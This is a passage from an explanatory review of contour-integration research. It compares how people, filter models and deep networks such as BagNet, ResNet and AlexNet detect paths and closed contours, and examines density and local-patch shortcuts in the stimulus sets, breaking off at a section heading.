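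That is plausible for people, but a program might exploit the remaining difference. Suppose that the average distance to natural neighbours is a fifth of a standard deviation larger for contour elements than for background elements, and that the elements are independent. A program that sums this measure over all 225 elements gets a d of only 12 × 0.2 / √225 = 0.16, and an AUC of about 0.55, because the background elements add noise. If the program knew which 12 positions to check, d would be 12 × 0.2 / √12 ≈ 0.69 and the AUC 0.69. Persike's contours always had one of two shapes and lay within the central 10 by 10 degrees of a display 17 degrees wide, so a program could narrow down the possibilities considerably.

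The check with round elements tests more directly whether people can find a contour by position alone. In Persike's demonstration, people could not detect a contour marked only by the positions of its elements, though a program still might.

Even for people, the check isn't conclusive, because a cue too weak to be noticed alone may still add to a stronger one. Persike found something similar with stripe width. When contour elements were both aligned and different in stripe width from the background, people did better than they would have if the two cues had worked independently. That result doesn't include a comparable measurement for density.

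Observers who can't yet use alignment may depend entirely on density. Lovell cites a study by Kiorpes, Bassin and Movshon (2001) in which macaques younger than five months could not detect circular contours without a density cue. A display with that cue might have made them seem capable of contour integration.

With matched pairs, which researchers have also used to train networks, an observer can't use position to tell which display contains the target but can still use it to decide where to look. If the path is evenly spaced in both displays, an observer who notices the even row has only a dozen orientations to check instead of more than 200.

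### Do people need to link orientations?

Controlling density leaves open how people find the path. Hess and Dakin (1997) tested how well a program could find it without links between neurons that prefer different orientations. The program passes each display through a set of filters. Each filter responds to one orientation and blurs the image enough to merge neighbouring elements of that orientation. The program then applies a threshold to split each filtered image into separate blobs, and chooses the display with the longest blob.

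The program found straight paths easily, but its accuracy fell much more steeply with curvature than people's did. The elements of a curved path have different orientations, so different filters respond to them and they never merge into a long blob. Hess and Dakin suggested that people may rely on a process like the program's in peripheral vision and on an association field in central vision.

Lovell confirmed in similar simulations that such a program can detect the paths used by Field, Hayes and Hess. Unlike Hess and Dakin, Lovell found that it also succeeded when neighbouring elements had opposite phases, which was supposed to defeat simple filters. Success at the task therefore does not prove that an association field exists.

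People and Lovell's program made different errors. People more easily find paths that turn by the same angle at every element and form a smooth arc, while the program did better with jagged paths, which turn left and right irregularly. The program probably did better with these because left and right turns partly cancel, so a jagged path keeps roughly the same direction and more of it fits a single filter. Lovell's observers also found smooth paths more easily in peripheral vision, contrary to what Hess and Dakin's suggestion implied. Lovell concluded that the idea of an association field was largely right, although the displays that had inspired it were potentially flawed.

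A less restricted filter program weakens that conclusion. May and Hess (2008) stacked the filtered images in order of orientation and allowed a blob to extend from one layer to the next, so that a curved path forms one long blob across several layers. According to Hess and colleagues, this program detects curved contours easily and fits a large set of human data very well. It uses only overlapping responses, without special links between neurons.

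May and Hess found evidence against the simplest filters. People could join finely striped elements over almost the same distances as coarsely striped ones, but a single filter large enough to bridge the gaps would hardly respond to fine stripes. Two stages of filtering can handle both the fine stripes and the gaps. Small filters respond to the stripes, their outputs are squared so that light and dark no longer cancel, and larger filters then bridge the gaps.

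The evidence for "orientation-specific linking" is strong if the term means that people must use the relation between an element's orientation and the direction of its neighbours, since the elements of snakes and ropes have identical positions and people detect only one of them well. The term can also mean dedicated connections between neurons, and the evidence for those is unsettled. Lovell supports such connections by citing a model by Geisler and co-workers that links edges according to how often they occur together in natural scenes. The model's responses to path displays correlated with people's at 0.87. Hess and colleagues consider both mechanisms compatible with much of the evidence and think that the brain may use either or both.

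Watt, Ledgeway and Dakin (2008), as summarised by Hess and colleagues, raised the more general objection that many patterns in human performance may reflect how difficult the task is for any observer, rather than how people solve it. A program using the best possible method might also detect curved paths less accurately. Ernst and co-workers (2012) tested this by generating contours from an association field, so that the best detection method was known. The ideal program was far more accurate than people, but its accuracy varied with the properties of the contour in much the same way. The decline with curvature is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Comparisons between equally difficult displays, such as snakes and ropes, are stronger evidence.

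None of this settles how much of the path people take in. They might do little more than register how many neighbouring pairs are aligned. The preference for smooth paths argues against that, because a smooth path and a jagged one with the same path angle contain equally well-aligned pairs. Telling them apart requires at least three elements, since only then can two successive turns go the same way or opposite ways. (A smooth arc is also more compact, which may keep more of it near the centre of vision, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

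Slightly larger groups could explain much more than groups of three. Persike reports a proposal by Tversky, Geisler and Perry (2004) that people detect a contour when any string of five neighbouring elements is conspicuous enough. A ring of 12 elements contains 12 such strings, but an open row of 12 contains only eight, so closed contours would be easier to detect even if people didn't register that they were closed.

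## The amoeba/no-amoeba image set and its remaining density cue

Gintautas and colleagues gave up the equal density of Gabor displays to make their images more like the line drawings of natural scenes used in earlier experiments on rapid recognition. Their amoebas don't depict anything, so knowledge of familiar objects should help little in finding them. Most of the protection against shortcuts comes from how they made the clutter.

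### How the generator works

An amoeba is a circle whose radius rises and falls with direction:

r(φ) = A₀ + Σ Aₙ cos(nφ + αₙ), for n = 1 to K

Here r is the distance from the centre to the outline in the direction φ. The first wave in the sum produces one bulge per turn, the second produces two, and so on. The program chooses the height Aₙ and the starting point αₙ of each wave at random. K is the number of waves, which vision scientists call radial frequencies. The experiment used K values of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Amoebas with two frequencies are smooth, and those with eight are irregular and harder to find.

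The images are 256 pixels wide. The program rescales each amoeba so that its largest radius is between 64 and 128 pixels and its smallest radius is between a quarter and a half of the largest. It then places the amoeba at a random position where the whole outline fits inside the image.

Next, the program cuts 16 gaps into the outline, one every 22.5 degrees around the centre. Each gap spans 5.6 to 11.3 degrees, which leaves fragments of 11.3 to 16.9 degrees. Where the outline is 80 pixels from the centre, a typical fragment is about 20 pixels long and a typical gap about 12.

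Clutter starts out as another amoeba with 16 fragments. The program divides these into groups of neighbouring fragments, averaging about two per group and never more than three. It then rotates each group about its centre of mass by a random angle between 22.5 and 157.5 degrees. The groups no longer follow an outline, but they stay in place, so the clutter has ink in roughly the same places as the amoeba it came from. In this respect the procedure resembles the one for matched pairs of Gabor displays.

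A target image consists of one intact amoeba and two sets of clutter. A non-target image consists of three sets of clutter.

### What matches in every image and what matches on average

Both kinds of image therefore contain 3 × 16 = 48 fragments. Gintautas and colleagues claim only to have eliminated "unambiguous indicators" of the target, and their design controls some cues much more tightly than others.

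| Cue | Target images | Non-target images | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fragments | 48 | 48 | In every image |
| Number of line ends | 96 | 96 | In every image |
| Total line length | Varies | Varies | On average |
| Short gaps between facing ends | About 32 | About 24 | Both kinds of image have them, but targets have more |

The numbers in the last row follow from the grouping. An intact amoeba has 16 short gaps. A set of clutter has about eight groups, so turning them breaks up about eight gaps and leaves the other eight intact inside the groups. A target image therefore has 16 + 8 + 8 = 32 short gaps and a non-target image has 8 + 8 + 8 = 24, not counting any that arise by chance.

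The paper is inconsistent about the number of fragments. Its description of the generator says that every amoeba has the same number, which makes 48 per image, but its discussion of the model's errors attributes some of them to variation in the number of fragments from trial to trial, with only the average fixed. The second passage most likely refers loosely to the amount of line in an image, which does vary and affects the total activity that the model computes.

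The number of visible pieces can vary too, because fragments that cross or touch merge into one. An intact amoeba never crosses itself, but turned groups might occasionally produce crossings, so even a count of connected pieces could weakly indicate whether an image contains an amoeba. Running the researchers' published scripts would show how large this effect is.

Total line length has the same average and the same spread in both kinds of image. Turning a group doesn't change its length, so the total is always the combined length of three random amoebas. A rule based on total length therefore fails whether it uses one cut-off or two. Small differences could still arise when fragments overlap or when the program rounds their positions to whole pixels.

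The brightness histograms of 1,000 target and 1,000 non-target images overlapped almost completely, and the summed responses of simple edge detectors also showed little or no bias. But a large overlap doesn't quite rule out a cue, since two bell curves of equal width that share 90% of their area still give an AUC of 0.57.

The arrangement of the ink can also differ, for example at the image border. When a turned group extends past the border, the program folds the protruding part back inside as a mirror image. Intact amoebas never extend past the border, so the folds come only from clutter and are 1.5 times as common in non-target images. If there is an average of one fold per five sets of clutter, counting folds gives an AUC of about 0.57.

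Edge directions may also differ slightly. According to the paper, the program picks each αₙ from a quarter turn rather than a full turn, so amoebas bulge more often in some directions than in others. Randomly rotating the groups would partly remove this pattern from the clutter. The later generator in *Director Field Model of the Primary Visual Cortex for Contour Detection* avoids the problem by using the full turn.

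### How quickly people find an amoeba

Five people took part in the experiment, one of them at only some of the exposure times. The two images, each about 7 degrees wide, appeared side by side for 20, 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask for 100 milliseconds. The mask contained randomly rotated fragments of all six amoebas used to make the two images. The researchers designed it to make the target practically invisible if the eye blended the target with the mask.

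People answered by clicking on a horizontal bar. A click far to the left meant that they were confident that the amoeba was on the left, and a click near the middle meant that they were unsure. A gap in the middle of the bar forced them to choose a side. The researchers calculated an AUC from these ratings and described its rise with exposure time t by the curve

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 20)/τ))

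They fixed the starting point at 50% for 20 milliseconds, where people were in fact guessing, and the end point at 100% for unlimited time. Only the time constant τ remained to be fitted. It was 29.8 milliseconds for amoebas with two radial frequencies and 90.6 milliseconds for those with eight. The fitted curves give the following accuracies:

| Exposure | Two frequencies | Eight frequencies |
|---|---|---|
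| 20 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 40 ms | 66% | 55% |
| 80 ms | 88% | 66% |
| 120 ms | 97% | 75% |
| 160 ms | 99% | 82% |
| 200 ms | Over 99% | 88% |

People found smooth amoebas almost without error after an eighth of a second, but their accuracy on the most irregular ones was still well short of perfect at the longest exposure.

### A model that weights pairs of edges

Gintautas and colleagues wanted to know whether links between neurons in V1 could explain these results. Their model begins with edge detectors for eight orientations at every pixel, each covering 7 by 7 pixels. To set the strength of the links, they ran the detectors on 40,000 target and 40,000 non-target images. For each active detector, they recorded the distance, direction and relative orientation of every other active detector within 32 pixels. They subtracted the non-target counts from the target counts, so a pair of edges gets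 a positive weight if it is more common in target images and a negative weight if it is more common in non-target images. They scaled the weights to add up to zero, so that randomly scattered edges have no effect on each other on average.

To classify an image, the model multiplies the activity of each detector by the weighted sum of the activity around it. It sets results below 0.5 to zero and caps the rest at 1. After up to four rounds, most of the clutter has faded and much of the amoeba remains. Given two images, the model picks the one with more total activity left.

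Before the first round, total activity hardly differed between the two kinds of image. Accuracy was above chance after one round, improved with further rounds, and levelled off below 100%. The model matched people fairly well on amoebas with two or four frequencies but did clearly worse on those with six or eight. Gintautas and colleagues suggest that complex shapes need slower processing in higher areas of the brain, though they add that separate weights for strongly curved contours might also have helped.

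Matching the model's improvement per round to people's improvement per millisecond gives an estimate that one round corresponds to 37.5 milliseconds in the brain. This is close to the measured delays between connected neurons in V1. The estimate assumes that people solve the task the same way as the model, so it can't be evidence that they do.

After one round, each detector's activity depends only on pixels up to 35 away (32 for the links and 3 for the detectors at the other end), and the model then adds up the activities. It is therefore a local-count classifier with patches 71 pixels wide. Minsky and Papert proved that no such classifier can decide connectedness, yet this one beats chance on the amoebas, which suggests that the images contain a local cue to the correct answer. After four rounds, the same calculation gives a width of 263 pixels, so the entire image can influence a detector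 in the middle.

### Why the largest weights were at short distances

Target and non-target counts differed most for pairs of edges that were close together. Gintautas and colleagues found this curious, since targets and clutter should be most alike at short range. They explain that even nearby edges are aligned more often in amoebas than in clutter, and that nearby pairs are so common that a modest difference in frequency produces a large difference in counts.

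A pair can therefore have a large weight without being especially informative. Suppose one kind of nearby pair occurs 1,100 times in targets and 1,000 times in non-targets, while one kind of distant pair occurs 100 times in targets and 50 times in non-targets. The nearby pair gets twice the weight (100 against 50), but a single distant pair is much better evidence of a target, because distant pairs are twice as common in targets as in non-targets, while nearby pairs are only 1.1 times as common.

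Given how the generator works, the short-range difference appears to come from pairs of edges that span a boundary between groups. Only these pairs can differ systematically between amoebas and clutter, because edges on the same fragment or in the same group turn together and keep the same relation. In an intact amoeba, many of the pairs that span a boundary lie on either side of a gap about a dozen pixels wide. In clutter, the turned groups usually point away from each other, so their ends are less aligned and further apart.

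The weights thus combine alignment with spacing. Making them add up to zero removes any difference in the total number of pairs within 32 pixels, but pairs at 12 pixels can still get a positive weight and pairs at 25 pixels a negative one, whatever their orientation. To separate the two, one could average the weights over all orientations at each distance and run the model with only those averages as a cue-only baseline for spacing.

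Gintautas and colleagues tried a simpler, hand-chosen set of weights. With these, an edge strengthens others that lie within a narrow fan ahead of or behind it and have a similar orientation, and weakens its other neighbours regardless of their orientation. Accuracy was lower but rose over the rounds in much the same way. The model evidently doesn't need finely tuned spacing information to find amoebas, but this result doesn't show how much spacing contributes to the weights it learned from the images.

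### How far density alone could go

Gintautas and colleagues concede that the density of target and clutter fragments was "not precisely equilibrated". They don't report the size of the difference, but the surplus of short gaps allows a rough estimate. Suppose a program counts pairs of line ends less than 15 pixels apart, whichever way the fragments point. If the 96 ends were placed at random, about 49 pairs would be that close. A target image has about eight more short gaps than a non-target image. Assuming a standard deviation of 10, which leaves some room for variation in amoeba size, the program's AUC would be Φ(8/(10√2)) ≈ 0.71.

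This program ignores orientation and needs patches only slightly wider than a typical gap. If it counted only ends that point at each other, few chance pairs would remain and the surplus of eight would be easier to detect. With a standard deviation of 4, the AUC would be 0.92. This second version would detect alignment, but only between two fragments at a time. These figures depend on guesses about the spread, which anyone could measure by running the scripts.

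The second figure conflicts with another of the paper's claims, that a few adjoining fragments would not be enough to solve the task. The claim holds for any single place in the image, because clutter also contains intact groups of two and three fragments, but it may not hold for a count over the whole image. Like the extra aligned pairs that a designer can plant in non-target Gabor displays, these intact groups weaken the cue, but there are too few of them to cancel it. Four or more consecutive fragments of an outline occur in clutter only by accident.

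The paper argues that people are unlikely to have reached near-perfect accuracy at long exposures from density alone, because amoebas vary widely in size and shape. This argument works well against any cue that grows with the size of the amoeba. An AUC of 0.98 requires the two kinds of image to differ by about 2.9 standard deviations. Variation in the largest radius alone gives the total length of three amoebas a standard deviation of about 11%, so the total lengths would have to differ by almost a third. The brightness histograms rule out a difference that large, which would be equivalent to adding an extra amoeba to the target images.

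Varying the amoebas' size offers less protection against cues that don't depend on size. The program that draws the images sets both gaps and fragments as angles, so their lengths grow with the amoeba and their average ratio stays at about 24 to 40. A detection method that compares the distance between two ends with the length of the adjoining fragments could therefore recognise a typical gap at any size. Varying the shape makes the ratio somewhat less consistent, because an outline that runs steeply inwards or outwards is longer for the same angle.

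Even so, the conclusion about people at long exposures seems right. The density cue's AUC of 0.71 is far below 97%, and people would have to estimate the spacing of 96 line ends in an eighth of a second to get even that much from the cue. To detect smooth amoebas, they almost certainly use the alignment of at least neighbouring fragments.

At brief exposures, people's accuracy is low enough that density alone could in principle account for it. On the fitted curves, they are right 66% of the time on smooth amoebas after 40 milliseconds, and they need about 100 milliseconds to reach 71% on the most irregular ones. However, nothing in the experiment shows that density does explain these scores. Accuracy fell as amoebas became more irregular, as one would expect if people were following contours, but irregular outlines also have longer and more variable gaps, which would weaken a spacing cue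 too. One could test whether density is enough by replacing the fragments with dots at the positions of their ends and measuring accuracy at each exposure.

This affects the comparison with the model because most of the evidence about timing comes from the range in which accuracy is still rising. If people rely partly on density in the first 80 milliseconds and on alignment later, the curve mixes two processes, and the estimate of 37.5 milliseconds per round does not describe either one.

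A trained network can measure spacing equally precisely across the whole image, has no time limit, and can learn very small differences from tens of thousands of labelled images. It can also combine cues. Four independent cues with an AUC of 0.71 each would together give 0.87. The argument from variety depends on the limits of a human glance, so it gives no reason to think that a network with a high score on these images has joined any fragments.

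It also applies only to the settings of this generator. *Director Field Model*, which shares an author with the amoeba study, keeps all its amoebas to about the same size, which removes much of the variety. Its generator also deletes clutter that runs parallel to the amoeba within 8 points on a 100-by-100 grid, because such clutter could make the amoeba easier to find. This leaves a band of sparser clutter around each amoeba, much like the empty corridor that a minimum distance creates around a Gabor path. The band did no harm in the original study, where every image contained at least one amoeba and the model had to recover its outline. If the task were to decide whether an image contains an amoeba, the band would be a density cue.

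### Deep networks on closed contours

Zhang, Watkins and Kenyon (2018), the last of whom had also worked on the amoeba study, turned from models of V1 to deep networks in *Can Deep Learning Learn the Principle of Closed Contour Detection?* They used edge cases of a closed-contour task to test whether convolutional networks learn the principle behind it. The networks handled new images up to a point but failed when the images varied more than the networks' capacity allowed. Zhang, Watkins and Kenyon conclude that the networks had not learned the principle, and argue that the task requires lateral interactions (links between units in the same layer) like those in the amoeba model.

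The breakdown is good evidence that the networks had no fully general rule for closed contours, but many other rules could explain it. A network that counts short gaps would fail when the gaps changed, and one that actually links fragments, but only over a limited distance, would fail when the contours became too long. Telling these apart would require changing the gaps and the contour length separately.

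The claim that lateral interactions are essential is harder to defend. A feed-forward network, which passes signals from layer to layer without lateral links, reached 99.95% on Funke and colleagues' closed and open outlines, although it failed on some altered versions of the images. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) later reported in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* that fine-tuning feed-forward networks on contour detection can give them a human-like ability to integrate contours.

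Another, more general reason for doubt is that, as Funke and colleagues point out, any recurrent network that runs for a finite time can be rewritten as a feed-forward one. The four rounds of the amoeba model would become four successive stages with identical weights. Lateral interactions may still be the more efficient design, since they reuse the same links in every round, and extra rounds can carry information further along a contour without new weights. A feed-forward network with a fixed number of layers has a fixed reach, which could explain a failure on sufficiently long contours. But the amoeba model gained little after its first few rounds, so running more rounds doesn't guarantee better results.

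## Closed and open contours judged from small patches

Funke and colleagues' network made very few mistakes in recognising closed contours, although they had also expected deep networks to struggle with the task. It seemed to require joining edges across much of the image, and earlier studies had suggested that networks trained on photographs rely mainly on small local features. To find out whether their network had joined any edges, they tested it on altered images and trained another network that could use only small patches.

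### How the images are built

The images are 256 pixels wide, with black lines on a plain grey background. Each has one main contour with three to nine straight edges. In a closed image the contour returns to its starting point, and in an open image it has a gap of 20 to 50 pixels. The clutter is 10 to 25 "flankers", with every number in that range equally likely. A flanker is either one straight segment or two segments joined at a corner, and each segment is 32 to 64 pixels long. Funke and colleagues kept the flankers at least 10 pixels apart and cropped any that ran over the border.

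The lines are solid, unlike those of the amoebas, so a program that counts local patterns could use the hole inside a closed contour as a cue. As a precaution, the researchers drew every picture in an open and a closed version with the same flankers, so the two are nearly a matched pair. Both versions contain a main contour, so its presence alone doesn't distinguish them.

*Comparing the ability of humans and DNNs to recognise closed contours*, a 2018 abstract, describes an early version of the task in which the same laboratory had already "minimised statistical regularities that could provide cues". That version also had photographs behind the lines to make the task harder for networks that are sensitive to texture.

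### What a plain count can achieve

The Euler number of a picture is its number of pieces minus its number of holes. If no lines touch, each flanker is one piece without a hole and adds 1. A closed main contour is one piece with one hole and adds 0, while an open one adds 1. A picture with 15 flankers therefore has an Euler number of 15 if the main contour is closed and 16 if it is open.

However, a closed image with 16 flankers also has an Euler number of 16. Euler numbers range from 10 to 25 for closed images and from 11 to 26 for open ones, with every value equally common within each class. Only a 10 or a 26 shows which class an image belongs to, and only one image in 16 has either value. A program that uses only the Euler number has to guess on the rest, so its accuracy is at most 1/16 + 15/16 × 1/2, or about 53%. Its AUC is 0.56.

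Total ink is no better as a cue. Suppose the gap simply removes 35 pixels of line and half of the flankers have two segments. The flankers then total about 1,260 pixels of line on average, with a standard deviation of about 350, and total ink has an AUC of 0.53.

Most of this protection comes from the random number of flankers. The paired versions would not protect against a program that received both versions of the same picture together, because the flankers would contribute equally to both Euler numbers and the open version's would always be higher.

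### People, ResNet and BagNet

Nineteen people saw a closed and an open image one after the other, for 100 milliseconds each, and had to say which contained the closed contour. They were right 88.39% of the time with black lines and 90.52% with white lines, a difference within the margin of error.

The network was a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. After further training on the contour images, it classified 99.95% of new ones correctly. This doesn't show that it judges closure better than people, who saw each image only briefly. People's 88% also came from a forced choice, which, on the bell-curve assumption used earlier, corresponds to about 80% when images are judged one at a time, as the network judged them.

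To test how well a network could do using only local features, Funke and colleagues trained a BagNet-33 on the same task. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built this network in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* by replacing most of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, which limits receptive fields to 33 by 33 pixels. BagNet is a local-count classifier that uses a deep network to score each patch separately, then averages the scores over the image.

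Changes to an image more than 33 pixels apart therefore affect BagNet's score independently, and Minsky and Papert's proof about connectedness relied on this same property. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. BagNet-33's top five labels still included the right one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold up their catch for the camera.

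BagNet-33 reached close to 90% on the contour images, with each patch covering less than 2% of the image. Borowski, Funke and colleagues (2019) stress in *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception* that the network can't combine patches the way contour integration would require.

### The leak

BagNet averages patch scores to get its answer, so a map of those scores shows exactly which parts of the image determined the answer. An ordinary ResNet has no comparable map because its top layers draw on such large regions. Funke and colleagues found that most patches scored close to zero and that open images had many more patches that counted towards "open". These patches often contained a line end on a short edge.

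Flanker segments in the training images were at least 32 pixels long, but the edges of a main contour could be shorter. A free end less than 32 pixels from a corner could therefore belong only to an open main contour. Cropping can shorten a flanker segment, but the shortened segment then stops at the image border. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels has a diagonal of about 46 pixels, so it can hold a whole flanker segment that runs diagonally. BagNet therefore needed some measure of the distance between the end and the corner, which a deep network can easily compute within a single patch.

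Neither part of this cue is enough by itself, because flankers also have line ends and closed contours also have short edges. Only open images contain short edges with free ends. Randomising the number of flankers doesn't protect against this cue, because it adds noise only to counts of features that flankers contain, and flankers contribute no short edges with free ends whether there are 10 of them or 25.

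A program that answered "open" whenever it found such an end, and "closed" otherwise, would classify every closed image correctly. To reach 90% accuracy overall, it would need to find such an end in 80% of the open images. In the other 20%, both edges next to the gap would be long.

A rule that uses somewhat larger patches can classify the images perfectly, so BagNet's remaining errors don't show that a perfect score requires contour integration. Suppose a program adds one point for every line end, including the cut ends at the border, and subtracts two points for every complete line of one or two segments in the middle of a patch. Flankers and closed main contours then score zero, but an open main contour has at least three segments, so it keeps the two points for its ends. This program classifies every image correctly if no lines touch.

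The longest flankers extend 64 pixels on either side of their corner, so the program needs patches 129 pixels wide, about half the width of the image. It works without checking that the main contour returns to its starting point, because the designers gave flankers at most two segments, a regularity unrelated to closure.

BagNet is a useful test because it can find a local solution that its user hasn't thought of. As with other baselines, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the patches may have been too small or the training too short. Using several patch sizes makes a low score more informative. Doshi and colleagues later varied receptive fields in this way for displays of Gabor elements.

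### Fifteen altered image sets

A local solution exists, but the ResNet may not have learned it. Funke and colleagues tested the trained ResNet, without further training, on 15 sets of images that differed from the training set.

| ResNet's accuracy | What differed from the training images |
|---|---|
| High (7 sets) | Curved contours less than 100 pixels across (two sets); an added closed flanker made of dashes; no flankers; more edges in the main contour; two-segment flankers with unequal segments; several curved open contours as flankers |
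| Reduced (2 sets) | Larger contours; binarised images, in which pixels have only two possible values |
| At or near chance (6 sets) | Line width (three sets); line colour (two sets); curved contours made of dashes |

Funke and colleagues chose the best decision threshold for each set separately. Otherwise, a change in colour might have raised all the scores and made the network classify every image as open, even if it still scored open images higher than closed ones. With the threshold adjusted, accuracy near chance means the scores of open and closed images overlapped almost completely.

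The failures with line width and colour are striking because neither affects closure, and people did just as well with white lines. But they provide little evidence about how the network judges closure, since all the training lines were black. If its early layers don't register a white line properly, the later layers have nothing to join, even if they are able to judge closure.

The failure with dashed contours is ambiguous for another reason. In training, a gap was what made a contour open. A network that learned this rule well would call every dashed contour open, and people would disagree only because they treat a ring of dashes as a closed contour.

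Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look, because removing the flankers makes the task easier for almost any rule, including a count of line ends. The set with curved open contours as flankers is more demanding, since open contours appear in both kinds of image. The network's success there is hard to explain by a rule based on finding the end of any line too long to be an ordinary flanker, but the network could still have relied on some other difference between the main contour and the flankers, such as size.

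### Unequal flankers separate the two networks

The set with unequal segments is directly relevant to the leak. Its flankers often had short segments, so short edges with free ends appeared in closed images too. BagNet failed on this set, while the ResNet did well.

A rough calculation shows why BagNet's cue became almost useless. Suppose that half of the flankers have two segments and that one of the two is always short. A closed image then contains about nine short edges with free ends, with a standard deviation of about three. If an open main contour adds one more on average, a program that counts these edges is right only about 56% of the time. The cue is again only a count, and the random number of flankers makes that count vary too much to separate open from closed images reliably.

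BagNet's failure supports the explanation drawn from its patch scores, which is that it used the available cue. The ResNet's success shows that it didn't depend heavily on that cue.

The ResNet may still have used the cue, since a network can combine several cues and lose little when one of them disappears. A more direct test would shorten one segment of a single flanker in a closed image and check whether the ResNet's score moves towards "open". If it does, the network uses the cue even though it doesn't need it.

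BagNet's failure also doesn't prove that the altered set is free of local cues, because the researchers tested a BagNet that had learned its rule from the original images. One trained on flankers with unequal segments might learn another rule. The program with 129-pixel patches would still be perfect, because these flankers still have at most two segments.

### Does failure show a missing ability?

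In their first account of the study, Borowski and colleagues concluded that the ResNet had not learned the concept of closed and open contours. They pointed to its failures with line colour and thickness, and to the fact that tiny changes in brightness, almost invisible to people, could reverse its answer. They argued that if the network relied on the same features as people, a change that reversed its answer should also make the contour look different to people.

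The later article is more cautious. Funke and colleagues still think the failures suggest that the network uses a different method from humans, but add that it is equally hard to prove that the network doesn't understand closure. They cite Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), which distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). Firestone makes a general argument and doesn't discuss the contour experiment.

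The distinction comes from linguistics, and psychologists who study infants rely on it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference in ability is real. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case only its vocal tract kept it from speaking, and it still didn't master grammar.

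Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each where equal conditions would be unfair. The first recommendation undermines the argument from tiny brightness changes. A network receives exact pixel values, but a person sees the image through a screen and an eye, which may lose the change altogether. When researchers required such changes to work on networks fitted with a model of the retina, the resulting images also misled people at brief exposures. A change that people can't see is therefore poor evidence about how people or networks judge closure.

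To keep the objection from excusing every failure, Firestone asks critics to identify a specific constraint and remove it, and treats a difference that survives as probably real. The main example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on problems of this kind, and all of them stayed at or near chance, although people find the problems trivial. Firestone found no superficial constraint that could explain the failure.

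Even this example is disputable. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on photographs, to high accuracy on all 23 problems of the test from which the task came, using 28,000 training images. Firestone regarded this as an inefficient, brute-force solution. Funke and colleagues reply that people come to the test with a lifetime of visual experience, so comparing learning speed isn't fair either. The results refute the claim that feed-forward networks can't learn the relation, but not the more modest claim that they need many more examples than people do within the test itself.

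Conclusions about closure can also depend on the measure. *Finding Closure* (2025) examined a related but different ability, whether networks treat incomplete shapes as wholes. ResNet-50 showed a robust effect on one measure but none on a second, similarity-based measure. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) cites research in which extra task demands hid what language models could do.

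The most likely constraint on the contour network is that it was trained only on black lines of one width. One could retrain it on the same shapes drawn in many widths and colours, then test it on new shapes. There is a precedent in the research on texture and shape that Firestone describes, where networks that had relied mainly on texture began to classify by shape once texture no longer predicted the label in training. If the retrained network handled new widths and colours but still failed on large or unusual contours, the case for a missing ability would be much stronger. If it succeeded on everything, the old failures would look superficial, but the new success would need the same scrutiny as the original 99.95%, starting with a BagNet trained on the new images.

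## Networks trained on displays with identical element positions

The local cue in Funke and colleagues' line drawings came from edge lengths. Doshi and colleagues avoided such cues by training networks on matched pairs of Gabor displays.

Each image is 512 pixels wide and divided into a 16-by-16 grid of cells, each 32 by 32 pixels. Every cell holds one Gabor element about 16 pixels across, for a total of 256. In half of the images, 12 elements form a path and point along it, as in the displays of Field, Hayes and Hess. The other 244 elements have random orientations. The program lays out the path in 12 steps of 32 pixels, starting 64 pixels from the centre of the image and heading towards it. At each step it turns left or right by a set path angle, plus or minus up to 10 degrees, and places an element in the middle of the step.

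The matched non-target image keeps all 256 positions and all 244 background orientations. Only the 12 path elements get new, random orientations.

### What identical positions rule out

Both images of a pair have the same number of elements, average spacing, most crowded strip, and emptiest corridor, and they match on any other measurement that depends only on element positions. Across a set of complete pairs, such measurements therefore have the same distribution in targets and non-targets, not just the same average.

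As in other matched pairs, element positions can still show where to look. The program shifts background elements by at most 9 pixels horizontally and vertically from the middle of their cells, but a path element can lie anywhere in its cell. If path elements are spread evenly over their cells, about eight of the 12 lie outside this range.

The starting rule may also leave a cue in the orientations of single elements. A nearly straight path that sets off towards the centre passes close to it, so most of its elements point roughly towards or away from the centre. By a rough calculation, about eight of the 12 do so to within 10 degrees. In an image with only random orientations, about 28 of the 256 elements do, with a standard deviation of 5. A program that counted them would be right about 75% of the time on the straightest paths, without comparing any two elements. On curved paths the cue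 fades quickly. (A straight path of 12 steps would also run past the border unless it was roughly diagonal, so it would be worth checking the published code for a preferred direction.)

### AlexNet's accuracy

Doshi and colleagues chose AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It is purely feed-forward, and Doshi recalls in John's (2025) article, *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, that they expected it to fail. They planned to add lateral links or feedback afterwards and see which helped.

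The researchers attached a simple classifier, a single weighted sum, to each layer and trained it to report whether a path was present. With random weights in the rest of the network, accuracy did not exceed 60% at any layer. With weights trained on ImageNet photographs, it peaked at 68%. When the researchers also trained the network's own weights on the contour task (fine-tuning), accuracy rose above 90% in the deeper layers and peaked at 94.3%.

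The network was fine-tuned on 4,992 images, divided equally among path angles of 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, and tested on 600 new images. It judged one image at a time. Assuming normal distributions, its accuracy of 94.3% would correspond to almost 99% in a forced-choice task.

The result refutes the claim that this task requires lateral links. It also makes checking for shortcuts more important, because fine-tuning reinforces any feature that separates the two kinds of image. Doshi and colleagues ran several checks to see what the network had learned.

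### Checking what the network uses

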